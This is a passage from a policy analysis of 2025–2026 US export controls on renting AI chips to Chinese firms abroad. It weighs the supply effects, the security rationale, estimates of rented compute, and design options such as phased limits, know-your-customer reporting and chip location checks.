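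Sellers' behaviour after the rule gives some support to the idea that caution spreads. The rule permits small rentals to Chinese companies without a licence, and Nvidia had said it would not supply customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. But *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that some companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. This makes commercial sense, because a seller earns a limited profit on each order, could lose far more if a violation led to penalties, and cannot easily check whom a neocloud will serve in a year's time.

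The argument is weakest when it extends from providers with Chinese customers to other providers. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in December that the supply chain and capital markets were "putting the brakes on anything related to China", and mentioned reports of suspended loans. That describes a retreat from projects linked to China. A bank that stops lending to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state with the largest cluster, may have more to lend in Texas. The argument therefore needs evidence of tighter terms for providers with no Chinese tenants and no sites in the five countries.

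### Caps and scarcity by decree

Brookings called the effect of the 2025 rule "artificial scarcity", because officials would decide how many chips about 150 countries could have, regardless of what customers were willing to pay. Patel and colleagues observed that a single cloud company could use up a country's three-year cap with one cluster of 13,000 GB300s.

In Malaysia, chips up to the national cap would have filled only about 27 megawatts, less than 1% of the 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction. Government assurances could have doubled the cap, but that would still have filled less than 2%. Only companies that BIS had approved in advance could have filled the rest. Filling 3 gigawatts would have taken around 17 nationally approved companies, even if each had reached its 2027 ceiling. So the severity of the shortage would have depended less on the national cap than on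 how many companies BIS approved, which nobody knew in January 2025.

Large US cloud companies might not have been able to fill the gap. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's existing plans for Malaysia would bring it close to the 7% limit for a single country. Brookings predicted that each approved company would concentrate on three countries, using 21 of the 25 percentage points it could place outside the top tier. It expected companies to choose large markets such as India and Brazil first, leaving many smaller countries with little. But most large US cloud companies were well below the 25% limit, according to SemiAnalysis' data, so they would not have had to ration their foreign sites this way for some years.

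If caps create scarcity, the same chip should rent for more in a capped country than in an uncapped one, and the difference should grow as the allowance runs out. Scarcity should also lead buyers to order early. ITIF gave the example of a country with a cap of 25,000 chips where three US companies each apply to ship 10,000. BIS would have to choose among them, so each company would have a reason to apply before it needed the chips. Requiring a purchase order would not deter a company willing to accept early delivery.

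The claim is weakest where it moves from scarcity in some countries to scarcity worldwide. A country cap does not reduce the number of chips TSMC makes. Patel and colleagues conceded that total shipments might not fall much, because companies would build more in the United States and allied countries instead. Critics can answer that chips also need electricity, and that developers had proposed campuses in places such as Brazil partly to escape long waits for power in North America. If caps moved chips from countries with spare power to countries without it, some could sit unused even if factory output stayed the same.

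In January 2025, when the critics were predicting scarcity, Patel and colleagues described H100 prices as "tanking". In 2026, the same caps would have applied to a much tighter market.

### Licence queues for permitted projects

A licence requirement can delay even projects that officials intend to approve. ITIF called the existing process for AI chips "unpredictable, expensive, and time consuming" when it covered only a few countries. The 2025 rule would have extended it to most of the world. Companies seeking advance approval would have had to meet 19 sets of requirements and satisfy the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Patel and colleagues wrote that a company that kept buying chips while it waited could use up its small-order allowance, or even its country's cap, and then learn that BIS had rejected its application.

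This objection applies to the 2026 rule more than the objection about caps does. Non-US companies need a licence for the five countries even if all their customers are local. BIS receives these applications at the same time as those from existing data centres with Chinese tenants, which face the February deadline. A neocloud that waits 90 days for 5,000 chips loses about $30 million in rent, even at the October price for the older H100, while still paying for the building.

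Records of how long BIS takes to decide on licences, and of how many projects with only local customers miss their opening dates, would show whether this is happening. Both should be compared with similar projects in countries where no licence is needed, because shortages of memory, turbines and transformers delay projects everywhere.

A queue for licences is less certain to reduce the compute available worldwide. In a shortage, a server maker can sell the waiting chips to someone else, so the chips are still used even though the original buyer's building stands empty. Worldwide compute falls only if sellers hold chips for buyers that may never get a licence, or if the chips end up where there is no power to run them. BIS could also approve routine applications quickly. In early December, the five-country requirement was too new for anyone to know how long approval would normally take.

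### Exemptions that favour large US companies

Critics also expect the rules to leave the market with fewer suppliers. Brookings called the companies that BIS would approve in advance a "cartel". It expected them to build close relationships with officials, use those relationships to keep newcomers out, and charge more because of the shortage. Patel and colleagues thought the 2025 rule clearly favoured Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and over neoclouds from capped countries.

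Size mattered in the 2025 rule because approved companies had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. Glueck wrote that thousands of ordinary commercial data centres did not meet it and had no reason to. A very large company can spread the cost of audits, staff checks and new equipment over many sites, unlike a neocloud with one building. Glueck nevertheless rejected the idea that the rule would protect US hyperscalers from competition, and Oracle's own position shows that being large and American was not enough to benefit.

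The 2026 exemption from the five-country licence depends on nationality, so a small American neocloud qualifies but a large Malaysian one does not. In return, exempt companies must report monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption has no 7% limit, so a US hyperscaler could take over any number of half-empty Malaysian data centres. Compared with the 2025 rule, this makes idle data centres less likely but a concentrated market more likely.

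An AI developer that needs a cluster by a certain date will prefer a provider that can promise delivery, and a provider with signed customers can borrow more cheaply. An initial delay of a few months can therefore put a provider at a lasting disadvantage.

When Nvidia complains about rules that favour hyperscalers, it is also complaining about its competitors. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in an interview reported by 龙 that Nvidia supports neoclouds because it fears a market that hyperscalers dominate. Every Nvidia chip that a neocloud rents out takes business from Google's and Amazon's own chips.

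If critics are right, US companies' share of new capacity, measured in megawatts, should rise faster in the five countries than in similar countries where the exemption makes no difference. A rise in neocloud failures would be weaker evidence, because neoclouds were already short of funding before the rule. In October 2026, Elon Musk warned that more than 200 of them could fail or merge, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected the shortages to pass, according to *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival* (Liang, 2026).

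Even a clear rise in concentration among cloud providers would not prove that supply had become less stable. Customers would have less choice and would probably pay more, but hyperscalers are less likely than indebted neoclouds to default when a tenant leaves. Critics would need to show that the remaining providers invest less or that a problem at one of them disrupts many more customers.

### Repeated changes and the cost of capital

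Even a well-designed rule can deter investment if nobody expects it to last. A provider that took out a four-year loan in January 2025 to build in Malaysia faced a national cap that month, the end of the cap in May, and a licence requirement in November 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that for much of that time it was also unclear which parts of the abandoned rule still applied.

Other US export policies were changing as well. According to MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal*, BIS delayed its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned, by about a year, to 9 November 2026. In January 2026 the government reopened a route for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China while Congress was considering limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security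 and Technology, describes these as "mixed signals". The remote-access rule was a further surprise because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, so companies that had learned to predict BIS's decisions now had to consider other parts of the government too.

Lenders charge more interest when a new rule could drive out a data centre's main tenant. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 2% chance of this each year, and that it would then lose half its loan. It needs about one extra percentage point of interest to cover the expected loss, or $10 million a year on a $1 billion loan. Some barely profitable projects would not go ahead at that higher rate.

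Multinational customers may also pay to protect themselves. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that the 2025 rule would lead companies to run "redundant systems" in different regions, use more suppliers and deal with more complicated purchasing. These changes would raise the cost of computing even if chip prices stayed the same.

There is some evidence that export controls hurt domestic suppliers. An April 2024 study by the New York Federal Reserve, quoted by the Asia Society, found that earlier controls imposed "significant costs" on the US firms whose technology they were meant to protect. Brookings feared that controls could also hurt suppliers in the longer term, because foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips. But lost sales are not the same as higher borrowing costs, and the study covered technology producers, not companies that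 rent out compute.

The boldest part of this claim is that capital becomes more expensive everywhere. Lenders can distinguish a data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant from one in Norway with a German tenant, and may charge more only for the first. They have some reason to worry about both, since the United States can add countries to the licence list and applies its remote-access control worldwide, but whether they worry enough to change their terms is an empirical question.

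Interest rates from November 2026 will not be enough to show whether the rule raised neoclouds' borrowing costs. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, a week before the rule took effect, which cast doubt on guarantees that Nvidia had given to neoclouds. Gioino (2026), in *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*, reported that neoclouds had the most to lose from the resignation. Huang had returned by early December, which may help to separate the two causes. If borrowing costs for neoclouds with no link to China rose in mid-November and fell when he returned, concern about Nvidia is the more likely explanation. If they stayed high, and rose again whenever Washington proposed another change, the critics would have a much stronger case.

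## The case that supply absorbs the restrictions and that security justifies the cost

Supporters of controls on rented compute say that supply can absorb the restrictions, because a scarce chip that a Chinese company is barred from renting will go to another customer. They also say that the security benefit is worth any remaining disruption. Either claim could be right without the other. The market might easily absorb a rule that did nothing for security, and a government might accept real disruption in return for a large security benefit.

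Most of what supporters have published is about security. According to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act in the House, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI.

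The claim about supply appears more often as a question or an assumption. Chip historian Chris Miller asked whether companies would "sell the same number of GPUs, just put them in different countries" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 panel discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have reasoned similarly in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on chip sales to China but limited sales of each product to half the quantity shipped to US customers. Such a limit makes most sense if Chinese and American buyers are competing for the same chips.

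### How the market could absorb a restriction

In the short run, the supply of AI chips depends on how many wafers and memory stacks factories can produce. If demand exceeds that supply, excluding some buyers shortens the queue without reducing production.

Suppose a rental market has 1,000 chips, all rented at $4.00 an hour each. Chinese companies rent 100 of them and other customers rent 900. For every 10-cent fall in the price, the other customers would rent 25 more. A new rule then excludes the Chinese companies. Owners have to lower the price to $3.60 before the other customers rent the 100 vacated chips. All 1,000 chips are then in use again, and the other customers have 11% more compute at a 10% lower price. The owners bear the cost, because their income falls from $4,000 to $3,600 an hour.

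In a severe shortage the owners may lose even less. If other customers are already waiting to rent 100 chips at $4.00, they take the freed chips at the old price, and the owners lose only the rent for the days or weeks between customers.

The outcome changes if some chips stand idle:

| Situation | Idle chips | Chips for other customers | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 0 | 900 | $4.00 |
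| Other customers take every vacated chip | 0 | 1,000 | $3.60 |
| 60 of the vacated chips find no customer | 60 | 940 | $3.84 |
| None of the vacated chips finds a customer | 100 | 900 | $4.00 |
| 50 chips that served other customers also stop | 150 | 850 | $4.20 |

Other customers are worse off only when the rule leaves more chips idle than the Chinese companies were renting. This could happen if, as critics fear, licence queues delayed projects that have no Chinese customers, or if nervous lenders withdrew from those projects.

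The example holds the number of chips fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two. Over longer periods, lower rents make new chips a worse investment. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made this point in reply to Miller, saying that Chinese demand had helped give the industry a reason to expand. Lower rents mostly reduce profits while chipmakers can sell everything they make, but they would begin to reduce production once supply caught up with demand.

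### Chips can go elsewhere, but buildings cannot

The market can absorb a restriction only if suppliers can redirect the chips, data centres are ready to take them, and the new customers pay a similar price.

Chips are easiest to redirect before delivery, when a server maker can sell servers ordered for Malaysia to a buyer in Texas. Chips running in Malaysia will probably stay there, but their owner can rent them to someone else over the network. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that American customers could presumably use the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Remote rental suits training better than services that must respond instantly or keep personal data in a particular country.

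Cloud providers can also exclude one customer while continuing to serve the rest. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a submission on US export controls, point out that providers already measure each customer's use to bill for it. A government can block a rental and still leave the chip available to local users, whereas blocking a shipment keeps the chip from everyone in the destination country.

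The argument is weakest on data centres. Patel told Miller that "you can't reshore everything", because Western data centres were scarce too and would not have room for many of the redirected chips. An empty hall in Johor reduces the world's supply of compute if electricity and buildings are the limit, but if chips are the limit, it mainly hurts its owner and lenders. In October 2026 chips seemed to be the tighter limit for TSMC's largest customers, though not for smaller providers without a site.

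A replacement tenant may also offer worse terms. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned compute in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. Few small customers will sign for more than one year, so a provider could fill its data centre again and still lose the long contract that supports its loan. A US hyperscaler could commit for longer, but it could bargain for a lower price because it would know that the provider needed a tenant quickly.

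Companies' predictions of these losses are unreliable. A member of the ChinaTalk panel recalled that companies had called earlier measures catastrophic and then told shareholders to expect no effect. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, so their financial reports are better evidence than their press statements.

### What rented chips allow a restricted company to do

An AI developer can train a model in a data centre abroad and download the finished weights. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, said on the ChinaTalk panel that a missile is useful only to whoever has it, while a company can use AI chips located anywhere by connecting remotely.

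The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that most Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips for training and increasingly use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model for its users). w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes the same split, with training in Southeast Asia and inference in China on chips such as Huawei's. Controlling only shipments therefore still lets Chinese companies train models abroad on American chips, which is the work they most want those chips for.

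Renting also helps Chinese companies compete abroad. According to The Irish Times, Alibaba and ByteDance use data centres in Southeast Asia to serve foreign customers as well as to train models. Tan adds that supporters of controls fear Chinese developers will use American chips to match the best US models sooner and more cheaply, and then take those models' customers.

The military argument rests partly on the Chinese armed forces' purchasing documents. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) draws on a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* concludes from the same study that the armed forces are trying to use AI in command, communications, cyber operations and intelligence.

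These documents are good evidence that the armed forces want AI, but they do not show that military units train it on rented foreign chips. Tan provides more relevant evidence, reporting that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through foreign cloud services, though this does not establish that they obtained it. Tan also notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips where they operate. The stronger concern is therefore that a commercial company could train a capable model abroad, and the armed forces could later adapt it and run it on their own hardware.

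Supporters also argue from the total compute each country can use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the US advantage in AI compute produced in 2026. With no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited exports of Nvidia's H200, it would have 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The estimate concerns sales, but the same reasoning applies to rentals, because a chip rented in Malaysia also adds to what a Chinese developer can train.

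BIS justified the November rule as a way to treat remote access consistently with physical shipments. This argument is sound as far as it goes, because if the United States has good reason to keep a chip from a company, it has similar reason to keep the company from training on that chip elsewhere. But consistency alone cannot show that the original restriction on sales is worthwhile, or that a similar restriction on rentals would be as easy to enforce.

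### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk asked the four largest US providers for their share, and none would say. BIS did not say how much compute its rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, complained in June that providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government. Its *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) calls American cloud services a possible "missing puzzle piece" for China's AI ambitions.

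Outside researchers work from news reports, tenders and company accounts. They count compute in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at eight-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. By this measure, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The unit does not account for memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
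| ChinaTalk, counting supply | Compute that Chinese companies use remotely | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| King | Compute that Chinese companies rent | About 0.67 million | 0.67–9 million |
| ChinaTalk, counting demand | All compute that China's AI industry needs | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |

ChinaTalk's count of supply gave each known project a range of possible sizes and added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres. It then applied a multiplier to allow for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk simulated the total by repeatedly drawing values from these ranges, the same method used in the companion estimate of smuggling, which made 200,000 draws. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The multiplier is mostly judgement, so the final range depends heavily on how many rentals the researchers assumed they had missed.

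*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business left about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US AI developers use left 11 million, and further adjustments for other buyers left about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies would have to rent all of these to reach the upper figure, and King considers a total near the lower figure more likely.

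The third estimate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, began with the work that China's AI industry does:

1. Chatbots, business services, surveillance and other inference keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
2. Chips used for inference are busy about 55% of the time, so this work requires about 431,000.
3. Training requires another 128,000 or so, for a total of about 558,000.
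4. Only about 20% of all China's chips are working at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk's supply count, which adds chips inside China to those rented abroad, also came to about 2.8 million. The match is weak support for the rental estimate, because the estimated 1.8 million chips inside China could do all the work alone if 31% of them were busy instead of 20%. Nobody knows the true percentage that precisely.

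In three reported deals, ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000, and the start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. Together, these chips are equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, or 13% of ChinaTalk's central estimate. That total includes capacity that was not yet running. When w.media reported the $2.5 billion ByteDance project, Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware.

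If ChinaTalk's central estimate is right, Chinese companies rent about 5% of the world's AI compute and 11% of the 9 million units King considers rentable. The 11% share is close to the one chip in ten in the rental example, which suggests other customers could rent this capacity in a market as tight as 2026's. Replacing Chinese customers would be harder in Johor, where they make up far more of the demand.

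The rented chips matter much more for China. They would increase the 1.8 million chips that ChinaTalk counts inside the country by more than half. King uses a lower figure for what China owns and estimates an increase of 80% or more. Such estimates differ partly because they count smuggled chips differently, since ownership figures like the 5% of world compute in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cannot be based on complete sales records.

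ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use this compute for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. Those delays would be a serious problem for a training run spread over many countries, but much less so for a run inside a single building. A site with 36,000 B200s could train a large model by itself.

Even a small rental can be useful. Tan writes that INF Tech's chips were enough to refine a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is probably right for the newest models, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which are about as fast as H100s at arithmetic. In theory, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could repeat that run in about three weeks.

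### How much of the security benefit would remain

If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, their total compute would fall by about 36% on ChinaTalk's figures if they replaced none of it, and by about 18% if they replaced half. The benefit of cutting off rentals therefore depends on how much compute they could get elsewhere and how good it would be.

Smuggling already happens on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. But smuggled chips are an imperfect substitute, because Nvidia does not service them and a large cluster needs regular repairs. Some customers may also hide their identities and keep renting compute, and Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips.

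The US government's January 2026 policy provides another substitute by letting Chinese companies apply to buy H200s, reportedly up to 75,000 per company. An H200 is roughly equal to an H100 in these counts, so one company's full allowance would replace more than 80% of the compute in ByteDance's planned Malaysian project. It is consistent to support the remote-access rule and oppose H200 sales, as IFP does, but a government that restricts rentals while approving large sales gives up much of the restriction's benefit. Chinese companies can also use Chinese-made chips, though their preference for Nvidia in training suggests that these are not yet an equal substitute.

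Chinese companies could also rent compute inside the United States, where the November rule probably does not apply. Patel told the ChinaTalk panel that ByteDance was among the largest customers of Oracle and Google. Tan thinks Chinese companies generally prefer third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. If the rule led them to use American data centres, they would keep their compute, but the US government could learn more about their work.

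Critics of the rule use the same point to argue that rentals are valuable to US intelligence. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers. This is a reason to be careful about closing American clouds to Chinese customers. The argument is weaker for Malaysian or Japanese providers, which the November rule mainly affects, because Washington cannot compel them in the same way.

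Some supporters accept that controls will also affect uses that pose little danger. Heim called export control a "blunt tool" and expected it to affect more products as ordinary chips became faster and more software used AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that Congress should cover the relevant cloud services but avoid low-risk software.

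The most serious harm may occur outside the rental market. Tan warns that the United States can use the threat of cutting off rented compute as leverage only once, and that China could retaliate. After BIS issued its Affiliates Rule in 2025, Beijing limited rare earth exports in response to both the rule and US tariffs. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which US defence manufacturers need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so China has reasons to avoid a wider break in trade. But Beijing can retaliate by restricting goods for which the United States is the more dependent side, and redirecting chips would not make up for the loss of those goods.

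## The case that design and timing decide

Some researchers think the form of a restriction on rented compute matters more for supply than whether there is one, which is what critics and supporters of controls mostly argue about. Two rules aimed at the same Chinese customers can have very different effects, depending on the threshold, the notice period and how much officials must do before a provider can act.

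Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made an early case that the design of the rules matters. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds because US companies could lose market share while China built up its own capacity. They preferred to identify the largest customers first and exclude those that posed a risk. Unlike an exported chip, cloud access can be withdrawn by the provider at any time.

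Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, expected other countries to put up with the 2025 caps only while complying cost less than switching suppliers, rival chips were too inefficient to be a mid-range alternative, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected. Of these, regulators directly control only the cost of complying. Harithas also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, but BIS abandoned it three months later.

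### Fixed quantities, licences and approval in advance

With a fixed quantity, investors at least know how much they can build. But the 2025 caps allowed fewer chips with each new generation, and Harithas calculated that a country's cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 6,400 of the chips he expected in 2027. Those 6,400 chips would provide as much compute as the 50,000 H100s, but the country would fall behind countries without a cap. He proposed revising the limits every year and setting higher ones for countries whose large data centre investments might otherwise be stranded, in return for stricter enforcement.

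A case-by-case licence has no ceiling, but applicants don't know when they will get an answer or what it will be. Harithas predicted that owners waiting for approval would lease their buildings to large US cloud companies to avoid missing loan payments.

An operator that obtains export approval before it borrows has much less to lose from a slow decision. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a way for data centres to get approval in advance, to allow "quick and reliable export" to operators the bureau had already vetted.

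Governments can also combine these methods. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) combines case-by-case licences with its limit of half the US volume, so the limit rises with that volume. Buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

### Thresholds and the counting of sites

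Egan and Heim proposed a threshold based on the total number of operations needed to train a model like GPT-4. They expected most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, so few would be near it.

The threshold in the November 2026 rule measures capacity instead. It allows restricted customers about 333 B200s, at roughly 36,000 TPP each. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models. The November threshold therefore affects much smaller customers, including well-funded start-ups, and many of them may be so close to it that a modest new order would require a licence.

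Capacity is easier to check than total use, because both sides know it when they sign the contract. Total use becomes clear only over time, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to set warnings at 50% and 80% of their threshold.

Counting linked data centres together does not stop a customer from renting 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated providers. Banks had a similar problem when clients split transactions to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold. Cloud providers could detect splitting by comparing customer records, but US competition law may restrict that. Splitting is less useful in AI than in banking, though, because large training runs work best on one connected cluster.

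*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests reviewing a threshold regularly, or tying it to a figure such as annual compute production, so that it does not tighten as chips improve. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how BIS adds up sites.

### Notice and existing contracts

If a government ends all existing contracts on one day, providers in a place like Johor must all look for new tenants at once and lower their prices to get them. Exempting existing contracts until they expire avoids this. But some Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have contracts of five to seven years, so a full exemption would delay much of the rule's effect into the 2030s.

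A government can instead apply the rule to new contracts immediately and reduce existing ones in stages. The November rule does part of this by giving existing services 90 days to obtain a licence. It has no stages, however, so a provider without a licence on the last day must remove everything above the threshold at once.

### Identifying customers instead of excluding them

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their clients are and who owns them. Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to do the same for very large customers, keep records, and report any customers with warning signs such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

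*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud provider can learn without reading a customer's data. Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. The provider can probably use technical data about the hardware to tell a large training run from inference. But it cannot verify details such as the training data without access to the customer's code and files.

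The US government started to build such a scheme. An executive order of October 2023 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Researchers continued to propose similar duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that large providers notify the US government of big data centres and large cloud jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also require providers to refuse unverified customers large amounts of compute.

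Reporting alone barely strains supply, because every chip stays in use. It also does not reduce the compute a Chinese developer can rent, so it cannot replace a restriction if the goal is to deny compute. It would be more useful as a first step. Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad differ more than tenfold, and a year of reports would have given BIS a much better idea of how many data centres a given threshold would affect. However, the customers BIS wanted to restrict would have kept their access for another year.

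Heim and colleagues warned that customers might move to countries with weaker oversight if only some governments imposed such duties. The United States can limit such moves by attaching the duties to its chips, as it did in November, so they also apply to a Malaysian or Japanese provider.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can detect diversion and verify who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing either.

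Avellar and Grunewald favour checking a chip's location with a test based on signal delay. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds means the chip is at most about 400 kilometres from the server. They estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The test works only after installation, so it would miss chips that smugglers divert during shipping, and a skilled user could manipulate the delays.

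Nvidia is developing a version of this test. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The law firm Steptoe (2025) suggested that on-chip verification could remove the need for complicated country rules.

That may be true for smuggling, but a chip in Johor that a Beijing company rents is in its licensed location. Location checks could therefore replace some of the scrutiny behind the five-country licence, but they cannot enforce limits on remote access. To enforce those limits, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much compute each provider supplies to each customer, using billing records and cluster logs. Neither method takes many chips out of use, so both would strain supply much less than a cap would.

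### One data centre under two designs

Suppose a neocloud has 2,000 B200s and rents 667 of them to a Chinese developer. Each chip earns $4 an hour, so all 2,000 bring in $5.8 million a month. The hardware cost about $139 million, based on the price per chip of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. If the neocloud borrowed 80% of that for four years at 10%, it pays $2.8 million a month on the loan. Power and other running costs are another $1 million, which leaves about $2 million a month.

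The developer's chips have a combined TPP of 24 million, twice the November threshold. If a licence requirement takes effect with no grace period, the neocloud must take back 334 chips on the first day. It can leave them idle while it waits for a licence, or rent them to someone else and have none available for the developer if BIS approves. If it waits 76 days, it loses $2.4 million in rent. The developer may also decide that half a cluster is useless for its training run and leave. The neocloud would then lose $4.9 million over the same period and barely cover its costs.

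Under the other design, the neocloud reports the developer's identity and use from the first day. The developer keeps all 667 chips for six months, then 500 for six months, and 333 after that. The neocloud can look for new customers before each group of chips becomes available. If each group is idle for two weeks, the neocloud loses less than $0.5 million.

| | Immediate licence requirement | Reporting with a phased limit |
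|---|---|---|
| Developer's chips on the first day | 333 | 667 |
| After six months | 667 if BIS approves, 333 if it refuses | 500 |
| After a year | 667 if BIS approves, 333 if it refuses | 333 |
| Neocloud's lost rent | $1.0 million if it finds another customer in 30 days; $2.4–4.9 million if it waits 76 days for a licence | $0.45 million |

The phased limit is much easier on the neocloud, but it gives the developer about 2.2 million more B200-hours than an immediate cut to 333 chips. That is enough for nearly two training runs of the size DeepSeek reported for V3. But if BIS approves the licence, the developer gets all its chips back, so the immediate requirement restricts it less in the long run.

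The type of chip matters as much as the design. 667 H100s would have a combined TPP of 10.5 million and need no licence. The same number of GB300s would reach 40 million, and the neocloud would have to take back 467 of them.

### Stockpiling, dishonest providers and compliance costs

Announcing a rule before it takes effect gives restricted buyers time to act. Steptoe lists early ordering among the ways Chinese companies have got around US controls. Early ordering is a serious problem for chip shipments, because a buyer can store the chips and use them for years. Rented computing time can't be stored, so during the notice period a cloud customer can only rent more chips, if any are free, and train as much as possible. A government can prevent the extra rentals by freezing new contracts on the day it announces the rule.

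Reporting schemes also depend on providers telling the truth. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner. They describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number labels after shipping the real ones to China. A neocloud that depends on one Chinese tenant would have a strong reason to hide that tenant's identity.

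But a licence requirement has the same weakness, because BIS learns about a tenant only if the provider applies or someone else reports it. Independent auditors and real penalties would help under either design. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

Small providers have more reason to complain. Egan and Heim expected low compliance costs because their scheme would affect only a few very large companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. By 2026, many neoclouds were large enough to exceed the November threshold but had few compliance staff. Powers (2026) adds in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department has been stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry, which is probably hardest on companies without their own export lawyers. Exempting small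 providers would lower their costs but also make them the obvious choice for restricted customers. Shared screening services are a safer way to save money, and chipmakers would pay for most of the location checks.

### Whether the licensing office can keep up

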